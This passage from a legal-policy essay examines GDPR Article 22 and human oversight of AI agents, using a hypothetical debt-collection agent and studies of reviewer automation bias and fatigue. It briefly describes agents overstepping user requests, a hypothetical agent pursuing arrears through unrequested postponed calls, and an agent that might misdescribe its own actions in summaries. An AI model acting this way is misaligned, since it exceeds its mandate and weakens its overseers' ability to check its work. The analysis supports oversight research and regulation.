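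If the manager looks at the history and can cancel fees before she decides, she has a real influence on the default, so her review is meaningful for the registration. It doesn't turn the earlier fees into human decisions, because they took effect before she saw them. Otherwise a lender could let an agent manage an account for six months and have all of its decisions count as human because someone signed once at the end.

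This version is still easier for the borrower because the default is clearly a decision, and the earlier acts are evidence of how the lender reached it. A court can consider all 60 acts without ruling on whether a series of acts is itself a decision.

### When nothing final happens

In the other version, the borrower pays off her arrears just before they reach €500. The lender registers no default and no manager signs anything, but she is €420 worse off once the payment plan ends.

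| Acts | Judged one by one | Judged as a series |
|---|---|---|
| 15 late fees | Probably too small, unless a court follows the reasoning on Ola's penalties or she has very little money | €180 over six months |
| Nine postponed call-backs | Too small, unless she missed an important deadline | A delay that allowed more fees |
| 35 messages | Too small | Perhaps some added pressure |
| Payment plan | Probably significant | €240 over 12 months |
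| **Loss that Article 22 covers** | **Probably €240** | **€420, if the total is significant for her** |

Even if decisions are judged one by one, it does not follow that the company owes no review. If the plan is significant, the borrower can usually obtain human intervention, citing the fees and postponed calls as evidence. But the reviewer would have to reconsider only the plan and could leave the fees unchanged.

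Even if a court adds the acts together, the borrower may not succeed. Suppose she has €70 left each month after rent, food and bills. The late fees averaged €30 a month while they continued, and the plan costs another €20, so a month with both would leave her only €20. A court could well consider that significant. It would be less likely to do so for a borrower who lost the same €420 but had €8,000 in savings.

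The sum of the charges also leaves out the effect of the nine postponed calls, which added no charges themselves. Assessing that effect requires asking what would have happened if the calls had not been postponed. The first call might have taken place in the second week, after two late fees. If the borrower had used it to move her payment date to the day after payday, she could have avoided the other 13 fees, worth €156. This comparison describes the harm better than a list of charges does, but it is harder to prove because nobody knows for certain what she would have agreed to on the phone.

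Sometimes the acts have a common cause that is easier to prove. People the ICO consulted expected wrong information in an agent's memory to significantly affect multiple decisions. For example, the agent might misread an early message and record that the borrower refuses phone calls. If it postponed all nine call-backs because of that note, treating them as nine unrelated events would be artificial. A reviewer who corrected the note could have prevented the later postponements.

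The borrower's case is easier than many others because the agent offered her an overpriced plan. If it had offered her the cheapest plan, she would have lost €180, and no single act would clearly qualify. Her claim would then depend almost entirely on adding up the fees or on the Ola ruling.

### Where a series starts and ends

Anyone who adds acts together has to say which ones. The late fees come to €30 in an average month, €90 in three months and €180 in six, so a company would choose the shortest period and a claimant the longest. Almost anything looks significant over a long enough period. A €10 monthly phone bill comes to €1,200 in ten years, although the customer may have no reason to complain.

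A court should count losses rather than payments, because the phone customer got a service for her €1,200 and the borrower got nothing for the extra €240. The court should probably also subtract any gains from the same series. If the agent waived a €50 charge in the fourth month, the borrower's net loss is €370. The court shouldn't subtract gains to other people, because a driver who loses £5,337 a year isn't better off when dynamic pricing helps somebody else.

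The period over which decisions are judged together is easier to define for an agent than for Uber's software. Uber's system makes a new calculation for each ride, and a driver may use the app for years, so it isn't obvious where one series of decisions ends and the next begins. An agent usually has a goal, such as recovering the arrears on one account for a lender. The series can then start when the agent receives that task and end when the borrower has paid or the lender closes the case. A good log will list the steps in between.

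The lender could exploit this by closing the task every month and opening a new one. It could also give the agent a broad goal with no end point, such as keeping accounts profitable. The ICO expects developers to make some agents open-ended. A court would therefore do better to ask whether the acts had the same purpose and affected the same person than to rely on how the company divided the work. Under that test, six monthly tasks to recover the same arrears would be one series.

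### Whether companies could know when the law applies

A more serious objection is that a series may become significant only after most of it has happened, while human involvement has to come before a decision takes effect. Suppose a court would consider €100 in late fees significant for a particular borrower, and the ninth fee brings her total to €108. If the whole series counts as one decision, the lender may learn at the ninth fee that it should have involved a person before the first.

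A court could avoid this by applying the law only from the ninth fee onwards. The lender would then need a person, or an exception, for each further charge, and the first eight fees would remain lawful. This rule is predictable but gives the borrower nothing for the first €96.

Alternatively, the court could ask what the lender should have expected at the start. The European guidelines refer to a decision's potential to affect someone, and an agent allowed to charge fees indefinitely could charge a great deal. The lender would then need safeguards from the first fee unless it had set a limit. This would protect the borrower better, but it would also require safeguards for many accounts on which the agent never charges more than one or two fees. That burden is much heavier in the EU, where the lender needs an exception, than in the UK.

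Either way, a lender can keep a running total quite easily. The ICO gives the example of a person who authorises an agent to make purchases up to a certain amount and requires it to ask permission above that. If the limit is €100 per purchase, the agent can still spend €900 on ten €90 items without asking. A €100 limit on total spending would stop it after the first item, because the second would bring the total to €180. A lender could similarly require its agent to refer an account to an employee before the account's total fees exceed €60.

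Limits are harder to set for delays, messages or poor shifts. Three postponed calls in a week may matter less than one that makes the borrower miss a deadline, and nobody can say in general how many messages amount to pressure. The objection about legal certainty is still partly valid for acts like these, although the law is also uncertain about single acts.

### Several agents and several companies

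A lender could divide the work between three agents, so that one charges fees, another schedules calls and a third chooses payment plans. Although no agent would carry out the whole series, this should make no legal difference, because the lender is still the controller of everything they do. The AEPD treats agents as means of processing, and using more of them doesn't split a company's responsibility for how it handles the same arrears.

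Whether small decisions are judged one by one or together may make a large practical difference. The ICO warns that using several specialised agents can make it much harder to understand what data a system uses and where it makes decisions. For example, an agent that charges fees may have no record of postponed calls, so an employee who reviews its log would see only 15 correct charges.

The lender chose this design, so it would be reasonable to expect the lender to reconstruct what happened. The Uber ruling on deactivated accounts is a possible model. Hiessl reports that the drivers only had to make a plausible initial case that no meaningful review had taken place, and the court accepted it because Uber could not rebut it. Similarly, a borrower who produced a statement with 15 fees and a list of missed calls could expect the lender to provide the combined records. But the court relied on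 Dutch procedural law, and other countries may require more from the borrower.

It is harder to judge decisions together when different companies make them. If the lender hires a collections firm that only follows its instructions, the lender remains the controller and the decisions are still judged together. Two companies can also be joint controllers if they decide together why and how to use the data. WIE International argues that Uber's Dutch and American companies are joint controllers. If it is right, Uber can't reduce the significance of its decisions by dividing them between the two.

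But suppose the lender charges €180 in fees and then sells the debt, and the buyer's own agent chooses the payment plan that costs the borrower €20 a month too much, or €240 in total. It would be unfair to hold the buyer responsible for fees it never charged, though it should still consider the borrower's current position. She is already €180 poorer, which makes another €20 a month more serious for her, and the buyer can see the fees in the account it bought.

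Even this may be impossible when the companies are unrelated. A borrower might have loans from five lenders, each of which uses an agent that costs her €84. She loses €420, just as in the collections case, but no lender could see what the other four were doing. Article 22 applies to what a controller decides, and making each lender answer for the total would stretch the article too far. A rule that limits every lender's charges, such as the Reserve Bank of India's requirement that late fees be reasonable, would help her more.

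## Whether instructions given in advance count as the human decision

Even if a court is willing to add an agent's acts together, the company may argue that a manager made the decisions in advance by choosing the goal, setting the limits and writing the policy, and that the agent only carried them out. If that is right, none of the acts was solely automated, and Article 22 doesn't apply, however seriously they affect the borrower.

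The argument has some appeal, because organisations have long made decisions by rule. A shop owner who sets a closing time of six has decided not to serve anyone who arrives later, without considering each customer individually.

### Accepting a payment card and building a system

Both sides can find support in the ICO's draft guidance. In one example, a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, and its software then accepts or rejects each card. The ICO says a human made this decision, not the system. But it also says that "merely designing or building" a system is not meaningful human involvement, because this happens too early to alter a specific outcome.

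That reason applies equally to the card rule. The business may have chosen its cards years before a customer reaches the till, and nobody changes the result for her. Timing therefore doesn't explain why the ICO treats the card rule as a human decision.

A better explanation is how much the software has to work out about the person. In the ICO's view, a decision involves some evaluation or analysis of personal information. Whoever chose the cards could have predicted the outcome for any customer from her card alone. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software decides who may rent expensive properties by analysing their letting history, landlords' ratings, payment behaviour and other signals. Its builders could not have predicted whom it would turn away.

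Predictability alone is not enough to make a decision human. A credit-scoring formula with 40 fixed weights leaves the software no discretion, and its author could work out anyone's score with a calculator. The formula still evaluates the applicant, and under the SCHUFA ruling such a score can be an automated decision. The ICO's draft makes an exception for a "simple rule" but doesn't specify how simple the rule must be. In another example in the draft, a factory's software predicts each worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift. Someone at the factory presumably chose the method and the range of pay, but the ICO still calls the decision solely automated.

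The exception could also protect harsh rules from human review. Suppose a lender refuses a payment pause to anyone who has missed two payments. Software can apply this rule without assessing anybody. On the ICO's reasoning, a human therefore made each refusal, and the borrower has no right under Article 22C to have a person reconsider it. The text of the EU's Article 22 contains no exception for simple rules.

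From 10 December 2026, many organisations in Australia must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make. According to the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a consultation paper from the privacy regulator, this includes programs that follow pre-programmed rules. A spreadsheet formula would count if it scored callers to a domestic violence hotline and staff relied on the score to decide whom to answer first. The duty falls on the organisation that "arranged for" the program, so setting the rules makes a company responsible rather than exempting it. The duty does not give anyone a right to contest the result.

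The ICO's draft doesn't say how to treat instructions to an agent. The regulator was collecting evidence about agents until 20 November for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

### Three instructions to a collections agent

A lender could give its collections agent instructions that leave very different amounts of evaluation to the software.

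| Instruction | What the manager has settled | What the agent must work out |
|---|---|---|
| "Charge €12 after ten days" | Who pays, when and how much | Whether ten days have passed |
| "Charge a fee where appropriate" | That some late payers should pay | Who pays, when and how much |
| "Reduce arrears" | The goal | Whether to use fees, calls, messages or payment plans, and for whom |

Suppose two borrowers are each 11 days late, one because she was in hospital. Under the ten-day rule, the agent charges both €12, as the manager intended. If the manager wrote "where appropriate", the agent might read their messages and charge only one. This may well be fairer, but the result depends on how the agent interpreted the messages. An agent told only to reduce arrears might charge neither borrower and postpone their call-backs instead. The manager never mentioned postponing calls, so the lender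 can hardly claim the manager decided to do it.

A small change in wording can leave much more of the decision to the agent. If the manager adds "unless there is a good reason" to the ten-day rule, the agent has to judge people's reasons. A limit also leaves room for judgement. If she caps fees at €60 per account, she has decided that nobody pays more than five fees, but the agent still decides how many to charge each borrower, from none to five.

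An agent may not apply even the ten-day rule as consistently as ordinary software would. The AEPD warns that an agent can respond differently to the same input unless the organisation strictly controls its memory, tools and information sources. A lender could test this by giving the agent the same account 100 times. If the agent charges the fee in only 80 runs, the manager's rule did not determine the outcome. It would be safer to let ordinary software charge the fee and use the agent for the messages.

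The lender might also combine a fixed rule with a broad goal, telling the agent to charge a €12 fee after ten days and otherwise to reduce arrears as it sees fit. On the ICO's reasoning, the manager decided on each fee. But she did not decide that one borrower would pay 15 of them while the agent postponed the call in which that borrower could have moved the payment date. The €180 total depends on the agent's choices as well as the manager's rule, even if every fee followed the rule.

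### Who uses the discretion

The wording of an instruction doesn't show who decides what it leaves open. The AEPD distinguishes four levels of agent autonomy, and the table applies them to the instruction "charge a fee where appropriate".

| Level of autonomy | How the lender charges a fee | Who judges whether it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes and the human operates | The agent suggests a fee and an employee charges it | The employee, if she considers the suggestion |
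| The agent and the human collaborate | The agent collects the borrower's messages and the employee assesses them with its help | Both |
| The agent operates and the human is consulted or approves | The agent prepares the charge and asks the employee | Mostly the agent, unless the employee looks at the case afresh |
| The agent operates and the human observes | The agent charges the fee while the employee monitors it | The agent |

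As the agent gets more autonomy, the manager's instruction stays the same, but discretion passes from the employee to the agent. A vague instruction matters little if an employee decides each case, but if she only observes, the agent has to decide what "appropriate" means. The ten-day rule leaves little to decide, so the level of autonomy matters less.

The AEPD calls the level of autonomy "a design decision of the controller". A lender that lets the agent operate while an employee observes has made one such decision, about how to run its collections department. That decision makes the lender responsible for the fees, but it does not prove that anyone there decided to charge a particular borrower.

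### The letter nobody read

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax case in the Federal Court of Australia, raised the opposite possibility, that nobody had made a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. The official handling the request typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent out a letter he had not read. The letter said the tax office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and that this sum included interest.

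Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already waived nearly all of the interest in the letter and could not decide the matter again.

Two of the three judges agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, promised to clear the whole debt, but they still ruled against him. A decision to waive the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest and did not even think he had the authority to waive so much, though in fact he had it.

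The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He would have asked whether sending the letter was part of the agency's normal practice and whether the outside world would understand it as a decision. He reasoned that an official who dictates a letter and signs it without noticing a typing error has still made a decision, and he saw no difference when the letter came from a template. He added that the legal concept of a decision "cannot be static" when computers can decide without human thought.

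The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, because government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, and calls this a missed opportunity to reconsider what a decision is.

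### An act without a decision

The majority's approach could make it hard for people to challenge what a government's AI agent does. Suppose a tax office tells its agent to reduce arrears, and the agent refuses a taxpayer's request to pay in instalments. If she asks a court to review the refusal, the tax office could answer that the manager who wrote the instruction had never heard of her, that no other official had considered her request, and that software has no mental process. If the court agreed, it would have no decision to review, even though the refusal would cost her money.

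If the country also had a rule like Article 22, the tax office might tell the data protection regulator that its manager had decided everything in advance. But it can't consistently claim both that the manager's instruction settled this taxpayer's request and that it didn't.

*Pintarich* has limits, however. Legislation had imposed the interest, so without a decision to waive it, Pintarich still owed the money. If a law instead requires an official to decide before charging a penalty, the lack of a decision might make the penalty invalid, which would help the taxpayer. The majority also accepted that its test might not suit every legal question. It would suit Article 22 poorly, because if every decision needed a human mental process, the article would have nothing to regulate.

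Australian legislation can avoid the problem by making someone the legal decision-maker. The OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal legislation, says that a computer system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. It also says that the law should nominate someone, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The law usually treats the system's decisions as that person's own, so the taxpayer would have a decision to challenge and someone to hold responsible. But the law could treat 5,000 refusals as a department head's own even if the system issued them while she was on holiday, so this technique doesn't mean that a person took part in any of them.

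### The case for counting instructions

The best argument for treating advance instructions as human decisions is that they can give people more control than case-by-case work does. If 20 employees each decide when a fee is appropriate, two borrowers with identical records may pay different amounts depending on who opens the file. Under a fixed rule, they would pay the same, and Huggins accepts that automation can make high-volume decisions more consistent. An employee who has to follow the ten-day rule doesn't consider the borrower's circumstances any more than software does.

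A written instruction also has an author and a date, and a regulator can read it. If it proves harmful, a manager can change it for 10,000 accounts in an afternoon. A manager who spends two days testing a policy on old accounts may influence the results far more than a clerk who confirms 400 recommendations a day.

These are good reasons to write clear instructions, but they don't all support the lender's defence. Consistency supports the ten-day rule but not the instruction to "reduce arrears", which lets the agent treat similar borrowers differently. Accountability doesn't require treating the instruction as a human decision, because a controller is already responsible for its automated decisions. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

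### Whether anyone considered the borrower

The main objection is that a manager who writes a general instruction has not considered the individual. She can't, for example, take account of a hospital stay that has not happened yet.

This objection has been prominent in the debate over a bill to amend Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, explain that the bill would let computer programs exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements or form a "state of mind". They contrast a benefit for everyone listed as a citizen in a database with a benefit for citizens at risk of poverty. Software can check the list as well as a person can, but deciding who is at risk of poverty requires judgement, and they argue that a human is better placed to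 make that decision on the merits of each case.

The bill would allow automation beyond the "low-value, routine claims" the government spoke of, according to UTS (2026), the university where Brennan and her colleagues work. The scheme's chief executive would have to write a standard operating procedure for automating evaluative decisions, which is a form of advance instruction. Brennan and colleagues consider this insufficient because the bill doesn't require staff to oversee individual decisions. A July amendment requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Australian Government, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). This gives people notice of the system but doesn't require anyone to consider their individual cases.

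More detailed instructions don't solve the problem. The OPC notes that parliamentary committees check whether a system would restrict an official's discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". If a public body writes a strict rule, it can plausibly say that a person decided, but applying the rule may be unlawful where the law requires an official to judge the case on its merits. If the rule leaves room for individual circumstances, the agent takes them into account rather than a person.

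Brennan and colleagues would allow automated discretion where it clearly benefits the person affected. A lender could apply this policy by letting its agent waive fees freely but requiring an employee to decide whenever the agent would refuse a waiver. The borrower who had been in hospital might then get a waiver immediately, and if the agent did not grant one, an employee would read her message.

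An advance instruction can also concern one individual. Suppose an employee reads the borrower's file, speaks to her and tells the agent to pause her payments for two months, then charge €12 if she misses the next one. If she misses it and the agent charges her, it is carrying out a decision that a person made about her. The lender then has a strong defence, provided nothing important has changed. If the borrower writes in the sixth week that she has lost her job and the agent charges her anyway, no person has considered that fact. The employee could tell the agent to come back to her if the borrower's circumstances change, but the agent would then have to judge which changes matter.

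## How well people review machine decisions, one at a time and in bulk

If a lender can't treat its instructions as the human decision, it needs employees to review what the agent does. The legal tests assume that a competent employee with enough authority, information and time will notice mistakes. Ben Green disputed this in a 2022 critique of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that their presence can make a faulty system look acceptable. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, cites him among the researchers who doubt that oversight is enough, and adds that the GDPR makes companies responsible for human review but sets no quality requirements for it.

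### What recruiters did with low scores

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment, reports that hiring managers using recruitment software often gave priority to the highest-scoring candidates and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of those near the bottom. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with said the software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves.

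In the ICO's case study, software labels job candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but she concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person formally made them, while a successful candidate for the same job may have received a decision that a human actually made.

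A manager's total review time can hide this. Suppose she spends ten minutes on each of 100 green candidates and three seconds on each of 250 red ones. She has worked for almost 17 hours but spent less than 13 minutes on all the red candidates combined.

Employers' general statements that they check AI outputs are weak evidence of how well they review decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. A company that carefully checks the applicants on its shortlist and none of the others could truthfully give both answers. The ICO also cites an industry survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

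### Reviewers who disagree with the software

Even an attentive reviewer may fail to correct a biased system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

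About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" system that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic system they discriminated against women instead. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair system did not remove the bias over nationality.

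But the reviewers often rejected the software's advice. Even when it clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. These reviewers would easily pass a test based on how often they overrode the software, and their decisions would probably count as human under Article 22, even though the advice made their choices more discriminatory.

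The experiment involved small sums and strangers, so it may not predict how a loan officer treats real applicants. Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that review could be worse in a workplace, because these participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An employee reviewing a late fee faces the same conflict if her department has to reduce arrears.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar influence in an experiment with 528 people. They chose among equally qualified men of different races for 16 jobs, with or without advice from simulated language models. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or neutral advice, but when the advice was biased, their choices tended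 to show the same bias.

### When experts receive wrong advice

Medical studies measure more directly whether experts notice mistakes, because researchers can compare each answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

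| Radiologists | Ratings correct with right suggestions | Ratings correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures probably overstate the problem in hospitals, where users might soon stop trusting software that made mistakes this often.

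Training in AI doesn't eliminate automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given correct advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

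Other studies found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support and changed their minds to agree with the software in 67 of them. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The study therefore puts automation bias at about 7% of all assessments. That total includes cases in which the software was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. Experts under time pressure did not defer to the software more often, but they made larger errors when they did.

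The type of participant also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would commit another crime. The evidence was much weaker among experts doing work that resembled their own. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught.

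A lender's reviewers would fall between these groups. They know more about loans than an online worker does about crime, but they have less reason to concentrate on a €12 fee on a stranger's account than a doctor has to concentrate on a patient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort. A lender that lets staff approve a fee with one click but requires a written reason to cancel it would therefore probably see fewer cancellations.

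### Approving an agent's requests

AI coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or delete a file. Their users make the same kind of repeated decision as an employee who approves a collections agent's actions.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are routine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests partway through each session. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

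Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. A lender might protect borrowers better with an automated check than with tired reviewers, but the check would add no human involvement.

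Users also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a commentary on Anthropic's usage data, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had largely switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. This can work well for a programmer who can undo a bad change, but it suits Article 22 less well, because the person has to be involved before the decision takes effect.

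Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. People may be reluctant to admit carelessness, so the true figures could be worse. However, 76.6% said they paid closer attention when an agent requested permission to write or delete something or gain more access to the computer. A lender's staff might similarly check a payment plan carefully but barely look at a late fee.

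The wording of an approval request can make careful review impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to "move call-back to Friday" has the same defect if it omits that this is the ninth postponement.

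People do better with a few clearly described acts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through 18 acts. Seven of the acts went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every act blocked about 60% of these seven and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some of the acts they let through may have been welcome, since 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight.

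Another group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule told the agent to go ahead, to ask first or never to do it. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They blocked only about 40% of the seven acts and were less strict than the people who had set no rules.

### What reviewers need besides time

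*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to override the system, the information to judge its decisions, the freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role.

The first three resemble the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement, but the ICO's list doesn't include intentions. The EDPS illustrates why intentions matter with Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff could in theory override the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set volume targets. A lender that rewards reviewers for the number of acts they clear would create the same incentive.

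More information doesn't always help either. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When software gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation, they chose significantly less accurately. An agent that explains each fee in one fluent sentence could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a process is automated if staff rely heavily on the software's recommendations. This is practical advice rather than an interpretation of Article 22, but following it would stop an organisation from assuming that a decision counts as human just because a person clicked to approve it.

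### The work of reviewing 600,000 acts

Suppose the lender in the collections case uses its agent on 10,000 accounts, and the agent takes 60 actions on each over 26 weeks. That is 600,000 actions, or about 23,000 a week.

At two minutes each, reviewing them all takes 20,000 hours. If an employee can spend 30 hours a week on reviews, the lender needs about 26 reviewers. At ten seconds each, the work takes about 1,667 hours, so two or three reviewers are enough. But each reviewer would handle 360 acts an hour and could hardly consider any of them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused very few dangerous commands after 50 requests. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each act reaches her fiftieth in just over eight minutes.

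Two minutes is enough to compare a payment date with the contract, but probably not to read six months of messages. If a reviewer costs €30 an hour, each review costs €1, which is affordable for a €12 fee but a lot for a routine reminder. The lender therefore has a good reason not to review all 60 acts in the same way.

### Four ways to arrange the reviews

The table compares reviewing every act, a sample of acts, only large acts, and a monthly summary of each account. It assumes that the agent chooses one payment plan for each borrower and that no other act involves more than €100. The review times are rough guesses.

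| What a person reviews | Time for each review | Total hours | Reviewers | Does it count as human involvement? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Every act | 2 minutes | 20,000 | 26 | Yes, if the review is genuine and comes first |
| Every act | 10 seconds | 1,667 | 2–3 | Very unlikely |
| 5% of acts, at random | 2 minutes | 1,000 | 1–2 | Only for the sampled acts, if the review comes first |
| Acts above €100 | 10 minutes | 1,667 | 2–3 | Yes, for payment plans only |
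| A monthly summary of each account | 5 minutes | 5,000 | 6–7 | Only for what the reviewer then decides |

If people reviewed every act, careful reviewers would catch many individual errors, such as a fee charged after a payment that arrived on time. But they could still miss the borrower's main problem. If the lender distributes acts as they arrive, each of the 26 reviewers sees only two or three of her 60. One approves a late fee and another approves a postponed call, and each may be right about that act alone. The lender could instead give each reviewer about 385 accounts to follow throughout, which takes no more reviewers. Whoever reviews the ninth postponed call would then have seen the first eight.

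A random 5% sample of all acts would include three of the borrower's acts on average, but it would have only a 5% chance of including her payment plan and about a 7% chance of including two or more of her nine postponed calls. Sampling accounts would be better. Reading the full history of 500 accounts, at 20 minutes each, would take about 167 hours. If the agent treats one borrower in ten this way, about 50 of the 500 accounts would show the pattern.

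The lender could then correct the agent for everyone, so such a sample is very useful for the effort involved. But it comes too late to count as human involvement in acts that have already taken effect, and the other 9,500 borrowers get no human decision, a limit that the ICO's rule on spot checks reflects. The EDPS adds that a sample may miss errors that affect a small group, and recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the software is unsure.

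If the lender reviews only large acts, it can spend ten minutes on each payment plan in the same total time as ten seconds on every act. This is a much better use of the time, because the reviewer can compare the borrower's plan with cheaper ones and save her €240 before she accepts it. A second employee could also assess each plan without seeing the first one's answer, which the EDPS suggests as a way to reduce bias, but this would take another 1,667 hours. If the plan is the only significant decision, careful review before it takes effect could satisfy Article 22. But no one would examine the late fees, worth €180, or the postponed calls.

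A monthly summary of the series of decisions is the only arrangement here designed to show how they add up. After two months, the borrower's summary would show about five late fees, three postponed calls and no conversation with staff. An employee who phoned her then and moved her payment date could prevent the other ten fees, which total €120. Claude Code's users also seem to engage more with an overview than with single steps, since they reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections may concern style rather than safety.

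The legal value of the summary depends on whether the employee makes a decision or only marks it as read. If she reads the borrower's messages and decides how the agent may treat that borrower in the following month, she has made a decision about an individual in advance.

If the agent writes the summary, it might describe nine postponed calls as "contact rescheduled". Ordinary software can instead count the fees and calls from the log, and the employee can open the original messages when the numbers look wrong. A limit on total fees could also trigger an early summary, so that a borrower in trouble doesn't have to wait until the end of the month.

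Combining monthly summaries with advance review of payment plans would take about 6,700 hours, or nine reviewers, which is about a third of the staff needed to review every act. The reviewers would have a chance to catch both the overpriced plan and the build-up of fees, but most of the fees would still legally count as automated decisions.

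## Supervising the whole system instead of each decision

A lender might owe the borrower no legal safeguards over her late fees, even if it reviewed its agent's accounts every month, because each fee is probably too small to be a significant decision. Some laws avoid this problem by regulating the whole system or process. The EU's AI Act, the Platform Work Directive and parts of the GDPR require organisations to examine how their software affects people, even if no single act counts as a significant decision.

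### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as medical devices. The others are intended for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, migration and essential services such as credit. The list is exhaustive, and a system's classification depends on the purpose intended by its provider (usually the developer).

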